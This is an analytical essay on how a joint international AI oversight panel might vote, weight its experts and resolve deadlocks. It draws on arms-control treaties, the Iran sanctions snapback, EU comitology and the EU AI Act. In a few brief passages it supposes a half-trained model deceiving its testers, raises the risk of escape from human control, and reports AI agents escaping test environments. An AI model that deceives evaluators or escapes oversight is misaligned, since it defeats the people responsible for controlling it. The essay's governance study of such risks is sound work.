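The method addresses a real problem, since fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke). *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the weights by calculating them from 80% of each study's test questions and scoring them on the rest. They beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with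 and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) raised the count to 42 of 49. The gain came from narrower ranges, since accuracy on new questions was slightly worse than with equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels had much larger differences in skill than the shuffled ones, so the best experts had not simply been lucky.

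Cooke helped to write all three of these papers, and earlier checks by other researchers were less favourable. Robert Clemen found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could have been chance, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these checks were biased because they removed one question at a time. Removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight when the method has to predict that answer. The reply is persuasive, but a rival method in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) did about as well as Cooke's. Over 45 studies, it had a 99.9% probability of being better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability of being better than Cooke's method. Using the experts' record seems to help, but Cooke's formula may not be the best way to do it.

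The weights could be politically difficult on a joint body. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations of eight experts in which the optimised weights were so concentrated that the panel was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.5 experts. With the five-to-four estimates above, a weighted mean would fall below 1% only if the five optimistic evaluators held about 95% of the weight. Cooke's method could easily give them that much, or almost nothing, depending on who did best on the test questions. If the top scorer came from State A, State B would in effect have accepted the judgment of one foreign evaluator.

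A milder use would be to remove evaluators who do very badly and count the rest equally. Tests on panels of language models give this some support. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), majority votes and equal averages were competitive when every member was strong but became fragile when unreliable members joined.

### Few outcomes to score against

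Test questions about catastrophic harm are hard to find. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Waiting for them to happen would defeat the purpose of the models.

Releases that cause no disaster give some evidence about which evaluator is more accurate, but it accumulates slowly. If one evaluator always says 0.5% and another always says 10%, about thirty such releases would favour the first by twenty to one. Reaching the same odds between 0.5% and 1.5% would take about 300, and the models would have changed greatly by then.

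The panel could score evaluators on short-term questions, but skill at these may not carry over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and skilled forecasters predicted both near-term events and threats to humanity. Accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Both groups also badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems achieved a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the skilled forecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the subject experts 8.6%.

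Questions closer to the evaluators' work might be more informative. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task such as hacking with access to an AI model. Before such a study, each evaluator could predict how many novices would succeed. The results would show who understands what the AI can do, but not who is right about how often attackers would try or how well defences would work. Two evaluators could therefore predict every study equally well and still give estimates of the chance of severe harm that differ twentyfold.

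## Deadlock, default outcomes and tie-breaking

Suppose the nine-member panel's charter requires seven votes to approve a model and seven to block it. A five-to-four split then passes neither motion, so the default outcome applies. If each evaluator independently approves 80% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, as in earlier examples, the panel deadlocks on 26% of safe models and 53% of dangerous ones.

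If a deadlock blocks the model, the panel approves 0.4% of dangerous models and blocks 26% of safe ones. If a deadlock approves it, the panel approves 54% of dangerous models and blocks almost no safe ones. A careless choice of default could undo everything drafters gain by negotiating whether approval takes six votes or seven.

A deadlock is also weak evidence that the model is dangerous. If one model in ten is dangerous overall, a model on which the panel deadlocks has an 18% chance of being dangerous. Blocking such models is then better if approving a dangerous model is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as blocking a safe one.

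### Release, training and public use

The same default has different effects at different stages.

| Stage | If a deadlock changes nothing | If a deadlock stops the model |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting release | It stays unreleased | It stays unreleased |
| Training run under way | The run continues | The run pauses |
| Already in public use | The service continues | The company withdraws it |

Pausing a training run does little lasting damage, because the developer can save the half-trained model and resume later. But if the run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a thirty-day pause wastes about $144 million. Withdrawing a model from public use also hurts users who had no part in the dispute, such as a hospital that relies on it. If the company has published the weights, the default hardly matters, because copies will keep running whatever the panel does.

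The side that the default outcome favours can win by delaying until the deadline passes. A deadline is therefore useful only if the drafters have also thought about who benefits when that happens.

### Two rules for starting an inspection

Two arms-control treaties have opposite defaults for a council that cannot agree whether to inspect a suspected violation. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty called the two approaches "red light" and "green light", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while a green-light rule requires a vote in favor.

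The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a red-light procedure, in which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the 41-member council twelve hours to do so and requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes. The members must also consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state facing it can vote, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors. If both states have seats, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough for the inspection to go ahead.

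The test-ban treaty adopted a "green light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if the treaty's council approves it. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must do so within 96 hours, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). Abstentions and absences therefore have the same effect as votes against, and 22 members can prevent an inspection without voting. Some states had wanted a two-thirds majority of 34 votes. The agreed threshold is halfway between that and a bare majority of 26.

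If each council were evenly divided, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead but the nuclear inspection would not. On the nine-member panel, the same fractions would mean seven votes to stop an inspection under the red-light rule, or six to start one under the green-light rule. A five to four vote in favor of inspecting a laboratory would therefore allow the inspection under the red-light rule but not under the green-light rule.

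The drafters could not copy the ban on interested parties voting without also changing the number of members or the number of votes required. Stopping an inspection takes seven votes, so if all six national evaluators had to abstain, the three international members could not stop even a frivolous one.

Once an inspection has begun, the test-ban treaty changes the default from one decision to the next.

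| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | If the council does not reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Continue after the first progress report | 26 to stop | The inspection continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | No extension |
| End the inspection early, on the inspectors' advice | 34 to keep it going | The inspection ends |

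A joint AI body could adapt the rule for ending an inspection early to training runs. Suppose its own testers find that a half-trained model is deceiving them and recommend a pause. The pause could take effect unless two-thirds of the panel (six of its nine evaluators) voted to resume training. State A's three evaluators and two international members would be one vote short of that threshold.

The test-ban treaty also makes it harder for a suspect to stall. An accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council must decide on an inspection by hour 96 even if the state has not replied. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a state that delays might face an inspection that a prompt answer could have prevented. Speed matters because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly, and a company could delete its training records even more quickly.

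Neither rule has been tested in practice. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, and the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. A red-light rule, which lets an inspection go ahead unless members vote to stop it, makes inspections easy to start, but a government may still hesitate to accuse a powerful rival.

Article III of the September 2025 draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* uses a green-light rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it by majority vote. A red-light rule, under which the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it, would fit the draft's aims better because an unnecessary inspection usually does less harm than a missed violation. The treaty could limit that harm by letting the inspected company conceal unrelated secrets, as the Chemical Weapons Convention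 does.

### The reversed veto in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted United Nations sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the limits, but Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to do so. Resolution 2231 solved this by having the Security Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

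Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they returned automatically. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive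 Plan of Action*, 2025).

The reversal still decided the outcome. An ordinary proposal to restore the sanctions would have had just enough votes from the same nine members, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

However, Russia's representative denied that the sanctions had returned, and Iran's foreign minister called any effort to revive them null and void. An automatic outcome is much less useful when a great power that has to carry it out denies that it happened.

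The right to give notice can also be abused. The United States announced in 2018 that it would stop giving Iran relief from American sanctions, but in 2020 it claimed that it could still bring back UN sanctions. It argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this, according to a document the UN circulated that year. Most Council members rejected the claim, and the UN sanctions did not return that year. An AI charter could take away a state's right to give notice if the state withdraws or stops complying, though someone would have to decide when it had stopped complying.

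In an AI council, a reversed veto would mainly affect models already in use. An ordinary veto would let State A keep its own company's model on the market even if every other member wanted it withdrawn. Under a reversed veto, State B could give notice and then veto the motion to keep the model, and the model's approval would lapse after thirty days. The Iran deal applied this rule to a country that had no veto, whereas the United States and China could each use it against the other's companies, and one use might quickly lead to several more.

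A milder version would keep the automatic expiry but remove the veto. Once a state gave notice, with evidence, the model's approval would lapse unless five of the nine evaluators voted to keep it. Neither state could withdraw the model alone.

### The European Union's deadlocks

The European Union has far more experience of deadlock, because its governments regularly fail to agree on genetically modified (GM) crops and the weedkiller glyphosate. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. Approval and rejection both need a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Agence Europe's *Reauthorisation of glyphosate, EU countries invited to vote again in November*. If there is no qualified majority either way, the result counts as "no opinion".

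In February 2014, EU ministers voted on a GM maize called 1507 under an older system of weighted votes. Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014) reported that nineteen countries with 210 votes opposed the maize, but rejecting it took 260 of the 352 votes. Five countries voted in favour and four abstained, according to Chemistry World. The EU's health commissioner then said the Commission was legally obliged to approve the maize.

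The four abstaining countries together had 65 votes, enough to have blocked the maize if they had voted against it. A member of the European Parliament told DW that an abstention is in practice a yes vote when rejection needs a qualified majority. Germany abstained because its politicians were divided, and under this rule its abstention favored approval.

Yet three years later the maize was still not authorised. Member states voted on it and two other varieties in January 2017 and again gave no opinion on any of them, according to EUbusiness (2017). The Commission had interpreted the default as a duty to approve but had not acted on it. The Cambodian court's default failed similarly, because it depended on officials to carry it out.

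Glyphosate's case differed because it was already on sale and its approval had an expiry date. After governments deadlocked in June 2016, the Commission extended the approval temporarily while it waited for a scientific opinion. In November 2017, Germany switched from abstaining to voting in favour, which produced a qualified majority for a five-year renewal. Governments deadlocked again in November 2022 over a one-year extension, but the Commission granted it (Agence Europe, *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year*).

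The largest gap between the vote and the outcome came in 2023. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against renewing the approval of glyphosate, while Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium were among those that abstained, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). Those five countries contain more than half of the EU's population, so the others could not have reached 65% for or against renewal even if they had all agreed. The Commission renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions, citing assessments by two EU scientific agencies (European Commission, *Commission Daily News*, 2023).

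When member states deadlocked, the decision therefore passed to the Commission, and indirectly to its scientists. The Commission complained about this power. WiredGov's *Comitology* reports that the Commission had to adopt 17 acts on sensitive products in 2015 and 2016 without a position from the member states. Governments could abstain, let the product through and blame the Commission.

In 2017 the Commission proposed several changes, including ignoring abstentions in the final committee vote, which the European Parliament summarised as a way to make "no opinion" less likely. Ignoring abstentions would not have settled every dispute. In one vote on the GM maize MON810, Greenpeace counted ten countries with 47% of the population in favour, twelve with 31% against and six with 22% abstaining. Without the abstentions, supporters would still have had only 10 of 22 countries and about 60% of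 the population.

On an AI panel, a rule against abstaining would at least make each evaluator's position clear. But drafters should expect that whoever decides after a deadlock will decide whether the most contested models are approved.

### The chair's casting vote

A casting vote resolves only an exact tie, so it would do nothing for a five to four split under a seven-vote threshold.

The International Court of Justice gives its president a casting vote. In 1966 its judges split seven to seven on whether Ethiopia and Liberia could challenge South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, where South Africa had introduced apartheid. President Percy Spender of Australia broke the tie, and the court dismissed the case after nearly six years. In 1962 the court had accepted jurisdiction by eight votes to seven, with Spender in the minority.

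The tie arose because one judge had died, another was ill and a third, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, did not take part. Khan later said that Spender had pressed him to stand aside. Whatever Spender's motives, the episode shows how a chair could exploit the rule. Suppose State B's evaluator chairs the nine-member panel, and five members want to approve a model while four, including the chair, want to block it. If the chair can disqualify one of the five, the vote is tied four to four and the chair's second vote blocks the model.

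The court tied again in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried a paragraph that left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. Three of the seven judges who opposed the paragraph thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful, while others objected for very different reasons. Members who vote the same way in a tie can therefore disagree with each other, and separate votes on each part of a motion would make their positions easier to see.

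An AI panel could reduce the chair's power by appointing substitutes, so that nine people always vote. It could also choose an international member as chair and let someone other than the chair rule on conflicts of interest.

### An umpire chosen by lot

Britain and the United States used lots to fill the neutral seats on two of the Jay Treaty commissions of 1794, which dealt with money claims. Each government appointed two members to each commission, and the four had to agree on a fifth. If they couldn't, each side proposed a name and they drew one of the two names by lot.

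Both commissions had to draw lots. The commission in Philadelphia, which heard British creditors' claims for old debts, drew an Englishman, John Guillemard. The commission in London, which dealt mainly with seized American ships, drew an American, the painter John Trumbull. Each country therefore had a majority on the commission that mattered most to its claimants.

In Philadelphia, the two American members kept losing by three votes to two and walked out in 1799. The treaty required at least one member from each side to be present, so the commission could not continue. Britain suspended the London commission in response. In 1802, the United States agreed to pay Britain £600,000 to settle the debts. The London commission then resumed and awarded American claimants more than ten million dollars.

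A fair draw favors neither side before it happens, but it gives each side a reason to nominate its most reliable partisan, because a side gains less from winning the draw with a moderate nominee. A single draw also fixes the umpire for every later case. A panel reviewing AI models could instead draw a new umpire for each disputed model from a list of people both states had already accepted. A state that lost one draw would then have more reason to stay for the next.

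### Leaving the earlier ruling in place

When the US Supreme Court divides evenly, the lower court's ruling stands but sets no precedent for other cases. In 2016 the court split four to four over President Obama's plan to protect about four million immigrants from deportation. An appeals court had upheld a Texas trial judge's order blocking the plan. The tie left that order in place, and the plan never took effect.

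This rule gives power to whoever decides first. Critics accused the states that sued of choosing a court where they expected a sympathetic judge. The rule also rewards anyone who can keep a seat empty while a favourable ruling stands. The Supreme Court had only eight members because the Senate had refused to consider Obama's nominee for the ninth seat.

If a tie on an AI panel left a national regulator's decision in place, State A would want its own regulator to approve the model before the panel met. It would be better for the joint body's technical staff to make the initial decision, provided neither state controlled their appointment. The panel would then need a majority to overrule the staff, who would have done most of the testing.

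### Referral to a higher body

The EU sends a deadlocked committee vote to an appeal committee, also made up of member states' representatives, but usually more senior ones. The European Commission wrote in 2017 that member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising a GM product, and that the appeal committee had always repeated the first committee's result. The Commission proposed a further meeting at ministerial level, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)85* (2017), but ministers from the same divided governments might well have deadlocked too.

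Referral to a higher body can also change the default outcome of a deadlock from blocking a measure to allowing it. Under *Article 30 Committee procedure* (2015), part of one EU regulation, the Commission may not adopt a measure if the committee gives no opinion. But the general EU rules then let the Commission refer the measure to the appeal committee, and if that committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may usually adopt it.

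A government that expects to do better in the higher body has little reason to compromise in the lower one. On an AI panel, State A's evaluators might reject a limited release if they expected a council of governments to allow a full one. Referral is more likely to resolve a deadlock well when the higher body has different members or new evidence. The EU's appeal committee ended the glyphosate deadlock in November 2017 with the same governments and the same evidence, but only because Germany changed its vote. The charter could keep the model blocked until the higher body voted to approve it, so that governments would not seek referral just to get a better default outcome.

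### A threshold that falls with time

Lowering the voting threshold after a set period guarantees an eventual decision, but it gives the larger side a reason to wait. Intelsat lowered its threshold for some contracts after sixty days, and the September 2025 draft treaty would replace consensus with a majority vote after 24 hours.

The Catholic Church tried a similar rule for electing popes and then abandoned it. A candidate normally needs two-thirds of the cardinals' votes. In 1996 John Paul II allowed the cardinals to switch to an absolute majority after about thirty failed ballots. Critics pointed out that a group with just over half the votes could refuse every compromise and wait for the threshold to drop. Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007, before any conclave had lasted long enough to use the lower threshold.

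If the threshold fell from seven votes to five after ninety days, five evaluators who wanted to approve a model could wait in the same way. Lowering it in response to new evidence would be safer. Under the earlier formula, with evaluators who are right 80% of the time, lowering the threshold from seven votes to six makes sense if new evidence raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of at least sixteen. Two independent clean retests would be enough if a safe model were five times as likely as a dangerous one to pass each retest.

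### Stalling under a blocking default

The main proposal is that silence or deadlock should block new models. The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach, allowing no monitored training run to start without approval. The calculation at the start of this section also supports it, since blocking is justified even if wrongly approving a model would do only modestly more harm than wrongly blocking one.

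But that calculation assumes honest evaluators. Under a seven-vote rule, State B's three evaluators can block every model from State A without showing that anything is wrong, and each month of deadlock helps State B if it is behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Six consecutive thirty-day retests would use up a lead of that size.

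Evaluators who object should therefore have to describe a danger that someone else can test, as in the retesting procedure above. They should also have to raise all their objections at the start, unless later tests reveal something new. These rules would limit how long State B could stall with weak objections but would not stop it from voting no at the end.

The charter could also reduce what a state gains by stalling. While State B's evaluators were blocking a model, the charter could bar State B's own companies from releasing an equally capable one. This would keep State B from overtaking State A in the market during the dispute. But State B could still train its own models, so removing most of the advantage would require freezing large training runs as well.

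Missing votes are easier to deal with than a deadlock caused by real disagreement. If State B's evaluators do not vote by the deadline, the charter could remove them from the count, so that approval would need five of the remaining six votes instead of seven of nine. That rule must not apply if State A caused their absence, for example by refusing them visas to visit the testing site.

With these limits, a blocking default still seems right for models awaiting release. A rival could misuse it, but a mistaken block is usually easier to undo than a mistaken approval. The argument is weaker for models already in public use, because a state could use a deadlock to shut down services that many people rely on. A better default for these models might resemble the EU's short extensions for glyphosate. The service would continue for a fixed period, but the company could not add customers or give the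 model new abilities until the panel had more evidence.

### Blocked models inside the company

Blocking a model's release does not stop its developer from using it. The company could have thousands of copies write software, design experiments and help train the next model. Keeping the model inside the company might be enough if the evaluators feared misuse by terrorists, but if they feared theft or escape from human control, much of the danger would remain and outsiders would see less of it.

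If a deadlock blocks only a model's public release, the developer can still use the model internally. The block might then give the public little protection while the developer keeps most of the benefit. Competitors would also have a reason to keep their best models private and never apply for release. The panel's authority should therefore start before release, and a deadlock should stop all use of the model except testing and repairs on isolated computers.

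The exception for testing is necessary because engineers usually have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. But a company could use the exception to hide ordinary work by describing almost any useful task as a test. The charter could limit the computing power used for tests and require the company to keep logs for the joint body's inspectors.

Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing access to large groups of AI chips, at first mainly to tell whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Telling these apart would not reveal a banned model running on the same machines as permitted ones. To find one, inspectors would also need a reliable way to identify which weights the chips had loaded.

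The restriction would have to cover the developer's own government, which might want a blocked model for its military or intelligence agencies. State A would probably resist foreign inspections of those agencies more than any others. If it won an exemption, State B would have to assume that any American or Chinese model blocked from public release might still be used by a rival's armed forces.

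## Who has the last word, and whether states would accept it

A government that wanted to use a blocked model could ask for an exemption or for the power to overturn the panel's decision. The charter could give the last word to the evaluators or to the governments. It could also let the evaluators' decision stand unless a set majority of governments overturns it.

Suppose the nine-member panel blocks a model from State A, and a council of fifteen governments, including State A and State B, oversees the panel.

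| Who has the last word | What State A needs for a release |
|---|---|
| The evaluators | New evidence that persuades the panel |
| The governments, by simple majority, after hearing the evaluators' advice | Eight of fifteen votes |
| The evaluators, unless two-thirds of the governments overturn them | Ten of fifteen votes |
| The evaluators, unless every government votes to overturn them | All fifteen votes, including State B's |

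### Technical findings and political limits

Governments, unlike evaluators, have the authority to decide how much danger is acceptable, but they are poor judges of test results. Usually, therefore, experts report and politicians decide, as when the European medicines committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes the legal decision.

A government that decides about a single model knows whose company will lose money, so it can adjust its idea of acceptable risk to suit the case. If governments instead set the limit in advance, such as a 1% chance of severe harm, and left evaluators to apply it, they would make the political decision before anyone knew which country's model it would affect. The evaluators would still have to make some political choices, such as how to score a model that cheats, and deal with some dangers that nobody had listed. But a limit agreed in advance makes it much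 easier to defend letting evaluators decide alone.

Evaluators may also soften their advice when governments are free to ignore it. If they expect the council to reject a block, they might recommend a limited release to keep some influence, even though they think that release is too risky. Publishing their findings before the council votes would make this harder, because other experts could compare the findings with the recommendation.

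### What an override does to the errors

An override can undo the panel's correct decisions as well as its mistakes. In the earlier example, where each evaluator approves 80% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, a seven-vote rule blocks 26% of safe models and releases 0.4% of dangerous ones. Suppose the council then released half of the safe models that the panel had blocked and only 5% of the dangerous ones. The share of safe models blocked would fall to 13%, but the share of dangerous models released would rise to 5.4%.

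If one model in ten is dangerous, this override does more good than harm only if a false approval is less than about 24 times as harmful as a false block. If drafters required seven votes because they thought a false approval was a hundred times as harmful, the override would defeat their purpose. The example is also generous about how well the council can tell safe models from dangerous ones among those its experts rejected.

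An override that lets governments stop a model the panel has approved has the opposite effect, reducing false approvals but adding false blocks. The charter could therefore set different majorities for the two overrides. Of fifteen governments, eight might be enough to stop an approved model, while twelve might be needed to release a blocked one. State A would object that eight unfriendly governments could keep its safest models off the market, so the charter might need to limit how long such a block lasts or require those governments to name a danger the panel can test.

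### The World Trade Organization's reversed consensus

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the strictest override rule in the table. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member rejects it, which Forethought calls "reverse consensus". Even the winning state would have to reject the ruling, and the members have never rejected one this way.

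The United States found another way to stop WTO rulings. A losing state could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard cases in groups of three. Every WTO member had to agree to each appointment, and from 2017 the United States refused to agree to any, complaining that the body exceeded its authority and missed its deadlines. By late December 2019 only one of the seven was left. A ruling under appeal cannot take effect until the appeal ends, so a losing state can now suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no members.

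The override rule never failed. The weak points were the appointment rule, which still required consensus, and the rule that an appeal suspends a ruling. A joint body's charter would have to address both. Members could stay in office until their successors arrive, and an outside authority could fill any seat left empty for ninety days. A block should also stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise, State A could get a model released by appealing and then refusing to appoint anyone to hear the case.

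The European Union, China and some other members have since agreed to send appeals in disputes between themselves to arbitrators. This preserves an appeal procedure for the states that want one, but the United States has not joined.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

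The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the membership rules. Each EU country, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel, as long as qualified people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. Nationals of these thirty countries must hold at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else, including nationals of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms and cannot work for an AI developer.

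Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed the Commission for these national quotas when it needed their approval for the regulation. Zenner doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and wanted people who had tested frontier models themselves. The quotas stop any of the thirty countries from holding more than three seats, or 5% of a full panel. The regulation sets no such limit for a single outside country, whose nationals could in principle hold all 12 remaining seats.

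The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes out of 60, while a request for information from a developer needs only a third. The regulation justifies the majority requirement by the possible consequences for the developer. But an alert only starts a review, and officials would have good reason to look at a model that 30 of 60 experts thought dangerous.

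The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert, starting once it has all the information it asks for. It can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request measures, which under the AI Act can include withdrawing the model from the market. It must inform the board of member states' representatives before it acts. If it acts, a rapporteur and two other contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

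The Office can also close the alert without acting. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. A joint body that copied this arrangement could easily require reasons in both cases, and governments would then find it more awkward to ignore a warning.

It is too early to judge how the European Commission treats the panel's advice. The panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

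The AI Office does not need an alert to act. It sent its first formal information requests to developers on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Officials who can restrict a model may therefore not know that they need to.

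### A council that could amend an expert report

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a 2025 paper from Oxford by Morse, Trager and Lall, would have given governments a limited power to overrule experts on a planned United Nations panel. Each year, 15 to 20 experts without ties to industry or government would write a report on AI, and a council of 40 states would review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' words would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes, so 14 states could block a change.

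The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, needs consensus among governments. Morse and colleagues thought their rule would suit a fast-moving field better, because no single government could hold up an annual report. They also wanted governments to have some influence, so that governments would take the report seriously.

However, the council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen states, who could not delete a sentence on their own, could therefore withhold approval until others agreed to delete it. The proposal calls the experts' text the default, which suggests that the report should appear anyway, but it does not specify what happens if the final vote fails. The UN created its panel in August 2025 with forty experts serving in a personal capacity and no such council.

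The two-thirds rule would also work differently for a model than for a report. A government that disagrees with a report can record its dissent in a footnote for readers to consider. A model is either released or not, so a dissenting government gets nothing unless the council can attach conditions to the release. The experts and the council's power to approve their appointment would also matter more. A council that wanted to block fewer models could approve more lenient experts and never need to overturn their decisions.

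### Officials without testers, and testers without authority

Giving governments the last word assumes that each has an institution with both the expertise to understand the evaluators' findings and the authority to act on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit in Washington, argues that neither the United States nor China has such an institution, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

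In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise in testing frontier models. But it cannot license or stop a model, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director have more political influence, but their main work is intelligence and network defence. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

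In China, the Cyberspace Administration controls the registration of generative AI services, and other ministries handle industrial policy, planning and policing. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks, but it has little technical capacity and cannot direct those ministries. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of research institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

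According to the Asia Society, the two governments' first AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, did not last because diplomats and national security staff ran it and the American side of the channel did not survive the change of administration. Mistrust probably mattered too, as the Asia Society accepts, so better-organised ministries alone would not be enough.

The same gap would make an override less reliable. If State A's council member has no testers to consult, it can judge the panel's finding only by who voted for it or by what the developer says. The evaluators would then decide most cases in practice, and the council would step in when a powerful company complained. Each state might need its own small technical office before its vote on an override could add any information. That office could also supply the state's three evaluators, but then the government would hear the same opinion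 twice.

### What states have agreed to before

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) examines the original voting rules of 266 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. In its model, the chance that an organisation uses unanimity falls from about 50% with five founding members to about 25% with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty. Majority voting is the norm among organisations of that largest size.

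An organisation's purpose also affects its voting rule. A focus on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, so a security organisation of average size (about fifteen founders) would have roughly a three in four chance of using it. Weighted votes are most common in development banks and funds, where the chance rises by 76 points, and in organisations that manage a commodity. A major power among the founders raises the chance of weighted votes by only 8 points.

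| Rule | Where it is more common | Compliance that Blake and Payton expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Small organisations, security, much of economic policy | Highest, because every state accepted the decision |
| Majority | Large organisations | Lower, though a state that loses one vote may win the next |
| Weighted votes | Banks and funds, commodity organisations | Lowest, because small members have little influence |

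The compliance column is theoretical. Blake and Payton did not measure whether states obeyed, and they coded only one rule for each organisation. Even if states do obey unanimous decisions more often, this may be because they agree unanimously only on things they would have done anyway. A body that gives each member a veto might have perfect compliance only because it has never asked anyone to stop a profitable model. Blake and Payton also note that unanimity tends to produce shallower cooperation.

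They also argue that powerful members can use threats or payments to make others comply with weighted votes. That would help the United States enforce a decision against a small state, but nobody could enforce one against the United States or China this way.

This record points towards unanimity for a joint AI body, but it is weaker evidence about what great powers will refuse. Forethought notes that Western powers joined GATT, where votes were equal, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. At the UN General Assembly, powerful states expected to be outvoted and made sure its resolutions would not bind them. Great powers have accepted equal votes when they could ignore the result or leave, but an AI treaty that allowed either would offer much less protection.

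### The dispute over the veto

Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto. Supporters of a veto can argue that even a perfect voting rule is worthless if the two countries with the most advanced models don't join. They can point to the UN Security Council, where the great powers insisted on vetoes, and to Trump's rejection of global regulation.

Their opponents reply that the states most likely to build a dangerous model would then be the ones nobody could stop. Disagreements between the United States and the Soviet Union often left the Security Council unable to act during the Cold War. Allies also block decisions. In 2011 Turkey held up NATO's planning for its operation in Libya because it objected to France's plans for political control, as Blake and Payton recount. NATO still took command within days, but its members were allies with a shared enemy.

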